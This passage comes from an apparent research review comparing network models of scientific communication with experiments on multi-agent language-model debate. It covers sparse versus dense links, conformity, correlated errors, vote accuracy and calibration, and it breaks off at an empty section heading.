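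The agents don't know any of this at the start. They investigate one argument at a time, discovering the attacks on it and the possible replies. A good theory can look bad for a while because someone has found an objection and nobody has found the answer. Agents compare theories by counting how many of each theory's arguments can be defended, as far as they know.

Agents work in teams of up to five, whose members tell each other everything once a week. On the same day, each agent may also exchange recent findings with someone from another team. The probability of this is 0.3, 0.5 or 1, depending on the simulation. Anyone who receives outside information loses a day of research.

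Borg and colleagues found no Zollman effect in simulations with 10,000 runs per plotted point. Outside contact made little difference in communities of up to 20 agents. With 30 or more agents, increasing contact made it more likely that everyone ended up with the best theory. The benefit was especially clear when a rival theory was nearly as good as the best one, a hard case where Zollman's model would favour sparse links. More communication added little time unless each exchange took three days instead of one.

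Part of the explanation is probably the kind of mistake these agents can make. In Zollman's model, a bad batch is a statistical fluke, and sharing it spreads the error. In the argument model, an attack is always real, and agents go wrong because they haven't yet found the reply, which more communication helps them find.

The agents are also slow to change their minds. They can stay with a theory for ten weekly evaluations after it has fallen behind, which might already provide the delay that sparse links provide elsewhere. But in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) found that such caution did not always have much effect, and that diversity went together with success only under specific conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues had considered the need for transient diversity one of the few robust results in this literature,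 since it held in all the models they discussed.

The argument model doesn't test a complete network. Even at the highest setting, an agent exchanges information with one outsider a week and shares only what it has recently learned. So the results support moving from little to moderate contact, but they don't cover the case where everyone hears everything. Borg and colleagues suggest that different models may suit different kinds of inquiry, in which case the models' results need not conflict.

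### Searching for good solutions

Many problems offer far more than two options. An engineer, for example, can change a design in thousands of ways, and each version has a score. Researchers picture the possible solutions as a landscape, where similar solutions sit close together and better ones sit higher. A rugged landscape has many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change will improve even though better ones exist elsewhere.

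Someone searching such a landscape can make small changes to their own solution or copy a better one from a neighbour. Copying raises a poor performer's score immediately, but if everyone copies the same early success, they all end up refining that one solution.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this process in a fully connected network and in a lattice where agents saw only those nearby. Agents in the lattice found better solutions in the long run. Mason and Watts (2012) got the opposite result with people. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, they ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 searched a map for oil. Groups in networks with short paths earned more, and He and colleagues note that this was true even on complex landscapes.

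Lazer and Friedman's networks differed in both the number of links and path length. Mason and Watts gave every player three neighbours in all eight networks, so their result concerns how far information has to travel rather than how much each person reads.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, traced the conflicting results to how agents copy one another. In their simulations of ten networks, those that spread information slowly did better when agents copied the best performer they could see, while faster networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts.

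A good new solution is rare at first, so agents who copy the most common one take longer to adopt it. This presumably keeps enough variety in the group for a faster network to be useful. Copying the most common solution is a different kind of conformity from Maitland's. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents are penalized for differing from others and may stick with an option they know is worse. The copying rule could reconcile the two earlier studies, but simulations alone can't show that players in the oil game copied the most common solution.

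A later experiment with people fits the first half of this account. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical models. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups in networks that spread information slowly consistently found better solutions.

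Problem difficulty also mattered in experiments with people. *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) describes an experiment in which people guessed numbers and saw their own and their neighbours' scores. Networks with local clusters did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while more long-range links helped on problems that needed less exploration. Rosenstock and colleagues cite the study as tentative support for their view that network structure matters when inquiry is hard.

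### Contact at the right time

Communication can also be intermittent. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. In some groups, members saw each other's solutions in every round. In others, they saw them only in certain rounds or never.

Groups in constant contact found the best route less often than groups with no contact, but their average solutions were better. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as the isolated groups, and their average solutions were about as good as those of groups in constant contact. Their solutions improved most when members saw each other's work after a period apart.

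The constant and intermittent groups had the same three links whenever they communicated, so a complete network didn't prevent exploration as long as people had time to work alone. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations. If agents began by copying each other, a fully connected group lost variety too early. If they first spent even one of ten rounds working together on new solutions, the fully connected network beat a chain on both its best and average results. Once copying began, everyone could reach the level of the best member in a single round.

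Long separations also carry a risk. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, ran Zollman's model on a 110-day record of real contacts, with links that faded when people stopped interacting. Parts of the network that lost contact with each other could reach different conclusions, and some agents received no information. In simulations of group foraging, *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) finds that agents search most efficiently at an intermediate level of connection, because isolated groups can't coordinate.

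### When fewer links help

These results narrow the case for sparse links to hard problems with scarce data, where early agreement is difficult to undo and few agents explore independently. Pressure to conform is a separate reason to limit links, even if everyone's evidence is sound.

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is strange to advise scientists to share less data precisely when data are scarce. They would rather researchers keep testing unpopular theories, or require more evidence before accepting or rejecting one. Either would prevent early agreement without making anyone ignore good results. Sparse communication makes more sense as a fallback for groups whose members can't easily change how they explore or judge evidence.

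An agent that reads more can also make better decisions itself while making those decisions less useful to others. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) studies people who decide in sequence and see some of the earlier decisions, but not the reasons for them. A network is never the best one for the last person to decide unless that person sees every earlier decision. How much the earlier people should see of each other's decisions depends on what information they have. In at least one simple case, the best network is a star, in which the earlier people decide independently and only the last person sees their decisions.

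## Do language model agents learn from each other as the modelled scientists do?

Zollman's doctors treat new patients in every round and tell their neighbours how many recovered. Agents in a standard debate answer a question, read each other's answers, and then answer the same question again. Even when the two groups have the same communication network, they exchange quite different information.

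| | Modelled scientists | Agents in a standard debate |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A fresh batch of trials every round | None after the question |
| What a link carries | Trial results | An answer and an argument for it |
| Errors | Independent runs of bad luck | Often shared, especially by copies of one model |
| Updating | Bayes' rule, counting each result once | Whatever the model does with the text in its prompt |

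New evidence moves the doctors towards the truth. When drug B is better, the average batch in Zollman's simulations has two more successes than failures, which multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.008. Ten doctors who see all ten batches would go from even odds to near certainty in about 115 rounds of average results. Agents in a debate get no new evidence from outside, so they can improve only by recognising a better argument or learning something from a peer that they had missed.

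### A model in which debate teaches nothing

Choi and colleagues model agents that update their beliefs by counting each other's answers. An agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two options.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it can see that gave that answer, including itself.

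Suppose five identical agents in a complete network each have a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. If four of them give the right answer, everyone's weights become 11 and 4, and belief in the right answer rises to 73%. If only three do, the weights become 10 and 5, and the belief falls to 67%. On average 3.5 agents give the right answer, so the expected belief after the update is (7 + 3.5)/15, which is still 70%.

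In this model, belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average belief in it stays the same.

A doctor's credence is also a martingale, but only from the doctor's own point of view. An observer who knew that B was better would expect the credence to rise, because the trial results depend on how well B works. In the debate model, the agents' answers depend only on what they already believe, so even an observer who knew the right answer would expect no improvement.

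The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents in a complete network meet this condition, as do separate groups of identical agents that never talk to each other, but agents in a ring may not. Choi and colleagues give the example of a ring of four agents with weights of 1 and 1, where only one agent answers correctly. After the update, that agent and its two neighbours have a belief of 2/5 in the right answer, while the agent opposite has 1/5. In the next round, the opposite agent's belief will rise by 0.05 on average, and its two neighbours' beliefs will each fall by 0.025.

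Those changes add up to zero. More generally, if all agents start with the same weights, an agent's expected belief in this model stays at its starting value in any network. Each new belief is, in expectation, a weighted average of the old beliefs the agent can see, and those all have the same expected value. Adding or removing links therefore can't change how often a typical agent is right.

### Links can still change the vote

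Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them would be right about 84% of the time. If they all copy one randomly chosen member before voting, each agent is still right 70% of the time, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the vote is also right only 70% of the time.

Less copying does less damage. If one agent copies another and the other three stay independent, the two matching votes are right 70% of the time, and the team then needs only one more right vote. When the pair is wrong, all three of the others must be right. The team's accuracy is

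0.7 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.3 × 0.7³ = 78%.

So sparse links could improve a team's vote even if no agent learns anything, because they leave more of the votes independent. But by the same reasoning, no links at all would be best, whereas Zollman's doctors need links to spread the evidence. The benefit of independence also depends on the agents usually being right, because when they are usually wrong, copying one member can be more accurate than voting independently.

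### Is the average really flat?

Choi and colleagues tested the theory with five agents on seven sets of questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a single agent averaged 62.0%, two rounds of full debate averaged 69.3%, and a plain vote averaged 72.4%. As with Qwen2.5-7B, voting accounted for all of debate's gain over a single agent.

They also tracked the accuracy of individual agents by round. Over five rounds, Qwen's accuracy barely changed on medical questions (80.2% at the start and end) and common-sense questions (82.3% to 83.4%), but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K word problems and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Choi and colleagues call the curves essentially flat, which seems to understate the last two declines. A single agent had scored 87.1% on GSM8K, so accuracy there may also have dropped in the first exchange, before the curve begins.

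A more direct test gave results closer to the theory. For each of three rounds and both models, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a sparse debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy never changed by more than 2.3 points in one round.

Scoring methods may explain why some earlier studies favoured debate. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate on GSM8K. With an older method of extracting answers from the text, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. The older method sometimes failed to find a right answer and marked it wrong.

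The martingale result fails if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this with a rule that made agents keep the right answer once they had given it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3% instead of 50.0%. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. In a usable version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round average accuracy over all seven sets from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

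Other theoretical work gives agents a more realistic way to favour the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that agents' belief in the right answer drifts upwards if they take account of each other's confidence and confident agents are more often right. More varied first answers increase the chance of success at the start but don't create this drift. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from training agents to criticise what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote. In Hu and colleagues' proof, a response that fits the truth closely makes right answers more likely in the next round. The two results are compatible because Choi and colleagues' agents count only answers and ignore the content of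 the arguments.

### Agents can recognise a good argument

Real agents do take some account of content. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, as the martingale model predicts, but that the newer Qwen3-4B sustained a gain from round to round. Over eight sets of questions, four Qwen3-4B agents debating for three rounds averaged 74.8%, and a vote among 20 samples averaged 71.6%. Most of this difference comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate's average advantage was 0.8 points.

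A controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence. They took moments from real debates in which some agents were right and others wrong, then changed only the peer's message, keeping the question and the agent's first answer fixed. They removed every stated answer from the messages so that the agent saw only reasoning, and they compared right and wrong arguments of equal length. They tested two models on two sets of questions, and in all four combinations the agent favoured the right answer more after reading the right argument than after reading the wrong one. Even the smallest of the four gaps corresponds to odds on the right answer about seven times as high.

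In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This result alone doesn't show that agents can tell right answers from wrong ones, since three messages supporting a wrong answer might have swayed them just as much.

Zhao and colleagues also break down debate's gain over a vote:

gain = M × r + U × s − V × d.

M is the share of questions on which the first vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and r is the fraction of these that debate corrects. U is the share on which no agent is right at first, and s is the fraction of these that debate solves. V is the share on which the first vote is right, and d is the fraction of these that debate makes wrong.

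In one team of four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, the first vote was right on 72.3% of questions and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so M was 11.7%. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, because the team had adopted some right answers that only a minority held at first. But at least one agent was right on only 76.3% too, so the team had lost other right answers entirely, and no agent was right on any question the vote got wrong.

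### Switching under peer pressure

In other experiments, the losses were larger than the gains. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates in ten teams of three agents, combining GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in different ways. On common-sense questions, debate made the vote less accurate in all ten teams. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On GSM8K, six teams improved and four got worse.

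Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was less likely to abandon a right answer the more peers shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

Some of this may not be conformity, because an agent that reasoned well could behave in a similar way. If three agents are independent and equally reliable, one that disagrees with both others should usually think it is the one that is wrong. The prompt also encouraged some deference by telling agents to use their peers' reasoning "as additional advice". But two peers deserve this much weight only if their mistakes are independent and the agent can't check the arguments itself.

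Later studies, including *Not All Flips Are Conformity* and *The Cost of Consensus*, find the same behaviour, though the harm it does varies. Models also react differently to the same network. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) told agents what their neighbours thought and found that how much this changed the agents' opinions differed substantially between two models.

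### Different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can give different answers and still be wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the error that samples share from the error that varies between them, using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Once the study subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Averaging many samples removes these remaining errors but not the model's average error.

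Mixing models has limited benefit because different models often make the same errors. In the same study, samples from different models had an error correlation of 0.59. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. The 60% figure for shared wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from this analysis, and random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Pairs of models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

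Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, it is

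n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Adding weaker models with different errors raised this figure. A mixed group of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. Replacing accurate agents with more independent ones may therefore make a team less accurate.

Shared errors limit votes as well as debates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Average correlations may understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in a group of 15 failed together far more often than expected from their pairwise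 correlations.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because models with little else in common can choose the same wrong option if it looks plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. A shared mistake is just as harmful to a team, though, whatever caused it.

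### Agreement without new evidence, and with it

Two experiments compare language model agents with older models of social learning. In the DeGroot model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. The network determines both how fast the group agrees and how much each starting opinion affects the result.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 20 agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The prompts specified how much weight agents should give their own previous opinion, and a separate model scored each message on a scale from "against" to "for".

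The DeGroot model was right about the speed. It predicts that disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ|)

rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of weights. Denser networks usually have a smaller λ. If all 20 agents gave their own opinion 80% of the weight and split the rest equally among their neighbours, disagreement would halve in about 3 rounds in the complete network and 70 in a ring. The measured times closely matched the formula.

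But the DeGroot model could not predict what the agents would agree on. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, its forecast was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to move in its favour. The agents seem to have drifted towards the language model's existing biases.

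These topics have no right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy. It suggests that the drift missing from Choi and colleagues' theory can come from a model's bias as well as from good arguments. On a factual question, drift from bias would help only if the bias favoured the correct answer. More links between agents would speed up agreement whether or not it did.

Agents behave more like the modelled scientists when they receive new evidence. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues asked networks of 12 and 23 agents to identify a film from three candidates. In each round, every agent received a private clue, such as "crime", and updated the probability it gave each film. It then saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own again.

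In the comparison model, non-Bayesian social learning, each agent applies Bayes' rule to its private clue and then takes a geometric average of its neighbours' beliefs. With two candidate films, for example, beliefs of 80% and 50% in one of them are odds of 4 and 1, and the geometric average of those odds is 2, or a belief of 67%. The language model agents' beliefs stayed close to this model for all 15 rounds and settled on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*, in both networks, even though the clues in the second were noisier and some belonged to the wrong film.

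Zollman's doctors would instead multiply the evidence from two separate batches, so they learn more from each exchange. Averaging is safer for agents that share beliefs, because a neighbour's belief may already include evidence the agent has seen. Firsova and colleagues designed the task to meet the conditions under which the theory guarantees success, and they used the same correct film in both experiments. The agents also kept receiving clues whatever they believed. The experiments therefore show that agents can combine new evidence over a network, but they can't reproduce the trap in which Zollman's doctors stop testing the better option.

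### Which premises carry over to debate?

That trap is central to Zollman's case for sparse links, but it doesn't arise in a standard debate. Every agent still has the whole question in its prompt and can work through a rejected answer again at any time. Unlike the modelled scientists, the agents also don't share independent results. An answer in the second round already reflects the answers from the first, so an agent that treats it as new evidence counts the same evidence twice.

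Other premises hold in part. Agents' first answers to hard questions often mislead, as small batches of trials do. Agents are also easy to persuade, sometimes too easy. Whether any agent favours the right answer at the start depends on the team. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, agents with the same model and role started with identical beliefs, because the study read their beliefs from the model's probabilities. Random sampling creates some disagreement between copies of a model, and using different models creates more, but on some questions no agent will have the right answer. Debates also usually stop after a few rounds, which leaves a slow network little time to catch up.

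Sparse links could still help for a different reason, which is that agents tend to conform to the majority and share errors. If agents made mistakes independently and most were usually right, following the majority would often correct an agent that was wrong. Shared errors make wrong majorities more common, and conformity then leads the agents that were right to switch to the wrong answer.

Suppose four of six agents give the same wrong answer and two are right, and each agent adopts the majority answer among those it sees, including its own. In the complete network, both right agents see four wrong answers and two right ones, so they switch. In a ring, each agent sees only three answers. If the two right agents are neighbours, as they are in 6 of the 15 possible placements, each sees two right answers and one wrong one, so both keep their answer.

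The ring's final vote is still four to two for the wrong answer. Its only advantage is that the right answer survives, so an agent can still argue for it or check it, and agents do respond to good arguments when they get the chance. This resembles Zollman's transient diversity, except that the sparse links protect a minority from social pressure rather than from misleading data. If that is why sparse debate works, showing agents their peers' arguments but hiding how many peers support each answer should give much of the same benefit without removing any links.

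## Does sparser debate produce more accurate answers?

Much of the interest in sparse debate goes back to experiments by Li and colleagues in 2024. They connected six agents in four different networks, from the complete network to the ring, and had them debate math problems, questions about images, and which of two chatbot responses was better. A choice between responses counted as correct if it matched a human rater's. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old.

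| Accuracy (%) | Self-consistency | Complete (D = 1) | D = 4/5 | D = 3/5 | Ring (D = 2/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| MathVista (images), GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
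| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

The ring cut input text by over 40% on the mathematics problems and by at least half on the response pairs. Accuracy changed little, falling by at most 2.8 points and rising by at most 3.5. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse debate is at least as accurate as full debate, but the evidence that it matches full debate is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

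### Are the differences real?

Removing links did not consistently make debate more accurate. On MATH, accuracy went from 64.0% with the complete network to 67.5%, then 63.0%, then 66.0% as links were removed. The network that scored lowest on MATH scored highest on GSM8K, so accuracy did not peak at a similar density on the two benchmarks. Averaged over all seven rows, the sparse networks' accuracy differed from the complete network's by +0.5, −0.6 and +1.0 points.

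The GPT experiments used only 100 questions each, so the largest gain amounts to three or four questions. If two networks differed on ten questions, with one right on seven and the other right on three, the first would lead by four points. But if the networks were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The paper's emphasis on the best sparse network also biases the comparison in favor of sparsity. The paper compares three sparse networks with only one complete network, so a sparse network would come first three times out of four even if density made no difference.

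The ring provides a fairer comparison, because it can be chosen as the sparsest network without looking at the scores. It matched or beat the complete network in all seven rows, and it scored one point higher when Li and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with four agents. This is the best evidence in the paper that sparsity improves accuracy. But the rows aren't fully independent, since several share a model or a task, and the network with D = 3/5 did worse than the complete one in five of the seven. It is hard to see why removing 40% of the links would hurt if removing 60% helps. When each agent saw a random selection of peers instead, none of the three sparse settings beat the complete network on GSM8K.

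Li and colleagues did take some care to reduce noise. They generated one set of first answers and reused it in every network, because most of the variation between runs came from those answers. This prevented a network from scoring higher just because its agents started with better answers. They also lowered the sampling temperature for the text mathematics problems to make the models' answers less random.

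The results still depend on the choice of questions when the first answers are reused. A different hundred questions might favour a different network, and the MATH questions all came from one algebra sub-task. Agents also still sample their later answers at random. Reuse adds a new risk, because any luck in the fixed answers affects every run. In a ring, for example, it matters whether two agents with the right answer happen to be neighbours. The margins the paper reports, between 1.4 and 2.3 points on MATH, presumably reflect only the variation between repeated debates on the same questions.

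### Why might fewer links help?

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. To test the first, they took three GSM8K questions, put two to five peer solutions in an agent's prompt, and varied how many were right. They sampled the agent's answer 100 times for each question. Seeing more solutions made the agent more likely to answer correctly when most of them were right, and much less likely to when most were wrong.

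An agent that simply adopts the most common answer would behave in a similar way. Suppose answers are independent, there are two possible ones, and the agent counts its own along with its peers':

| Chance that each answer is right | Agent sees 3 answers | Agent sees 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | right 78% of the time | right 84% of the time |
| 30% | right 22% of the time | right 16% of the time |

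So dense debate should help individual agents on easy questions and hurt them on hard ones. Three questions are too few to tell whether it would help or hurt them overall on a typical test.

This also doesn't explain why a sparse team's *vote* would be more accurate. In the earlier example of six agents split four to two, the ring sometimes preserved the minority's answer, but the majority's answer won the vote either way. For the team to vote more accurately, agents with the right answer have to persuade a majority that is wrong.

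The second explanation is that sparse teams take longer to agree, and the extra time improves their answers. More time didn't reliably help in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, where eight agents each read two peers per round. With GPT-4o-mini and new peers drawn each round, teams averaged 76.9% over five sets of questions after 14 rounds. Teams that stopped at round 3, after two exchanges, averaged 77.3% and used about a fifth of the tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, did better at round 3 than at round 14 on all three sets tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 58.7% at round 3 and 54.7% at round 14. GPT-4.1 did better with the longer debate on two of the three sets.

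These results are evidence against long debates in general, but weaker evidence about long disagreements, because the agents may have already agreed before many of the later rounds. The study also gave every agent two peers throughout, so it can't show how a denser team would have scored.

### Two, four or nine peers

*The Cost of Consensus* tests density more directly. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated for three rounds, and in each round after the first, each agent read the answers of two, four or nine randomly chosen peers. As a control, ten agents revised their own answers over the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. All four teams voted at the end. The arithmetic questions come from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and the knowledge questions cover college-level subjects such as physics and accounting.

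| | 2 peers | 4 peers | 9 peers | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: accuracy | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic: agents behind the top answer | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Arithmetic: tokens per question | 8,251 | 11,134 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Knowledge: accuracy | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Knowledge: agents behind the top answer | 81.6% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 81.0% |
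| Knowledge: tokens per question | 7,854 | 10,316 | 17,401 | 6,170 |

Reducing the number of peers from nine to two more than halved the cost and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the last two peers lowered the cost further, and accuracy rose by 1.3 points on arithmetic and 6 points on the knowledge questions.

Agents conformed almost as often with two peers as with nine. On the arithmetic set, they adopted the previous round's most common peer answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine. Limiting each agent to two neighbours may therefore not be enough to protect this model from social pressure.

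Sparse links may help preserve right answers held by a minority. On the knowledge questions, at least one of the ten agents ended with the right answer 83% of the time when each had two peers, compared with 74% when each had nine. The sparse team's vote was no more accurate, though, so those agents were usually outvoted. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because a team that spreads its answers over four options is more likely to include the right one. On arithmetic, where lucky guesses are rare, the two figures were within a percentage point.

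In another control, the study tried to separate the effect of reading more text from the effect of what peers write by giving agents peer reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on arithmetic with this irrelevant text and 58.8% with real peer answers, so prompt length did not explain its lower score with real peers. Ministral scored 48.3% alone, 31.3% with irrelevant text and 20.7% with real peers, so most of its loss came from having more to read. Removing links might therefore help one model by shortening its prompt and another by reducing peer influence, while summarizing the peers' answers would address only prompt length.

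### Studies that favour more links

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reports that denser networks do better on average, but its agents don't debate. Each agent writes or revises a draft and passes it one way through a network, and a separate critic on every link tells the next agent what to improve. The tests, mostly with GPT-3.5 and about four drafting agents, covered general knowledge, short programs, larger software projects and creative writing.

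| Network | Average score over the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Fully connected with some links removed at random | 65.2 |
| Fully connected | 63.2 |
| Star | 62.7 |
| Chain | 60.8 |
| Tree | 60.2 |
| Layered | 56.3 |

According to the paper, the fully connected network beats the tree, which beats the chain, but in its reported averages the tree scored slightly below the chain. The layered network, which the paper describes as moderately dense, came last. The best network was a sparser version of the fully connected one. It did at least slightly better than the full version on every task and took about half the time. This result is closer to Li and colleagues' conclusion than to the claim that density helps.

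Each link in this design also adds a critic and at least two exchanges, so four drafting agents need three critics and at least six exchanges in a chain, but six critics and at least twelve exchanges in a fully connected network. The paper suggests that denser networks did better because they prolonged the reasoning. The shape of the network mattered far more than its density on some tasks. On general knowledge questions, the chain scored 66% and the tree 34%, although a tree and a chain of the same size have the same number of links. These agents seem to have difficulty merging several drafts into one, since reversing a network so that more drafts converged often lowered its score.

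In 2026, Huang and colleagues compared five arrangements of the same agents: no communication, full debate, a chain, a hub that reads all the other agents' answers, and a tree in which answers pass upwards through pairs. They combined four open models, each with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters, with five prompt styles. In the full debate, each agent revised its answer once after reading all the others. The question sets covered trivia, popular misconceptions, advanced knowledge, grade-school mathematics and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.

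Individual agents improved more in networks where agents read more. Compared with no communication, the average agent's accuracy rose by 4.7 points in the debate, 3.6 in the chain, 1.6 in the tree and 0.1 in the hub network. The averages for the tree and hub network are low partly because most agents in the tree and all but one in the hub network read nothing, so communication could not improve their answers. A tree and a hub network of 15 agents both have 14 links, a density of 0.13, but seven agents in the tree read other agents' work, while only one does in the hub network.

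Vote accuracy stayed fairly stable across the five arrangements. The best single arrangement averaged 65.2% over the five sets. Debate can make individual agents much more accurate without improving the vote if they mostly adopt answers that the majority already had.

The hub network also shows how much answers change without any influence from peers. On the misconception questions, 23.1% of the agents that were right when working alone were wrong in the hub network, although almost none of them had read anything from their peers. Presumably they sampled a different answer the second time. The figure for full debate was 25.6%, so ordinary randomness may explain most of the right answers that seemed to be lost because of debate. In the chain it was 31.7%, which is harder to explain by randomness.

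### Can users still trust a large majority?

Even if density barely affects accuracy, it could affect how well the size of a majority indicates whether its answer is correct. In the ten-agent test, the average share of agents behind the top answer on the knowledge questions rose from 81.6% with two peers to 90.1% with nine, while accuracy stayed at 60.7%. The share therefore exceeded accuracy by 21 percentage points with two peers and 29 with nine, compared with 14 among agents that never communicated. On the arithmetic questions, the gap was 19 points with two peers, 25 with nine and 12 without communication.

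Huang and colleagues measured the same problem with expected calibration error. They grouped questions by the share of agents behind the winning answer and compared that share with how often the answer was right. If 80% of agents support the winning answer in one group and it is right 65% of the time, the error for that group is 15 percentage points. The overall error is the average across groups, weighted by the number of questions in each, and it counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

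| Arrangement | Average calibration error (points) |
|---|---|
| Full debate | 14.6 |
| Tree | 14.8 |
| Hub | 17.6 |
| No communication | 18.0 |
| Chain | 19.5 |

Full debate did best here, which seems to contradict the ten-agent test. The likely reason is that agreement before debate was too high in that test and often too low in this one. The ten copies of Qwen already agreed more than their accuracy justified, and debate made them agree even more. In Huang and colleagues' mixed teams, wrong votes were often scattered over many answers, so a modest majority on trivia or grade-school mathematics was right more often than its size suggested. Debate would increase agreement in those cases too, bringing it closer to the true accuracy. On the misconception questions, where majorities tended to be larger than their accuracy justified, more agreement would widen the gap. The error also varied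 so much between question sets that the table's ranking is only a rough guide.

Communication made agents' successes and failures more alike whether or not it improved calibration. In a regression over 4,325 pairs of agents, the correlation between two agents' results was 17.9 points higher in the chain than without communication, 11.8 points higher in the debate, 6.8 in the tree and 1.2 in the hub network. The number of answers each agent reads can't fully explain this order, because an agent in the chain reads, on average, about half as many answers as one in the debate. But every later agent in the chain reads the first agent's answer, so an early mistake can affect all the answers after it.

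### Sparse debate against a vote of equal cost

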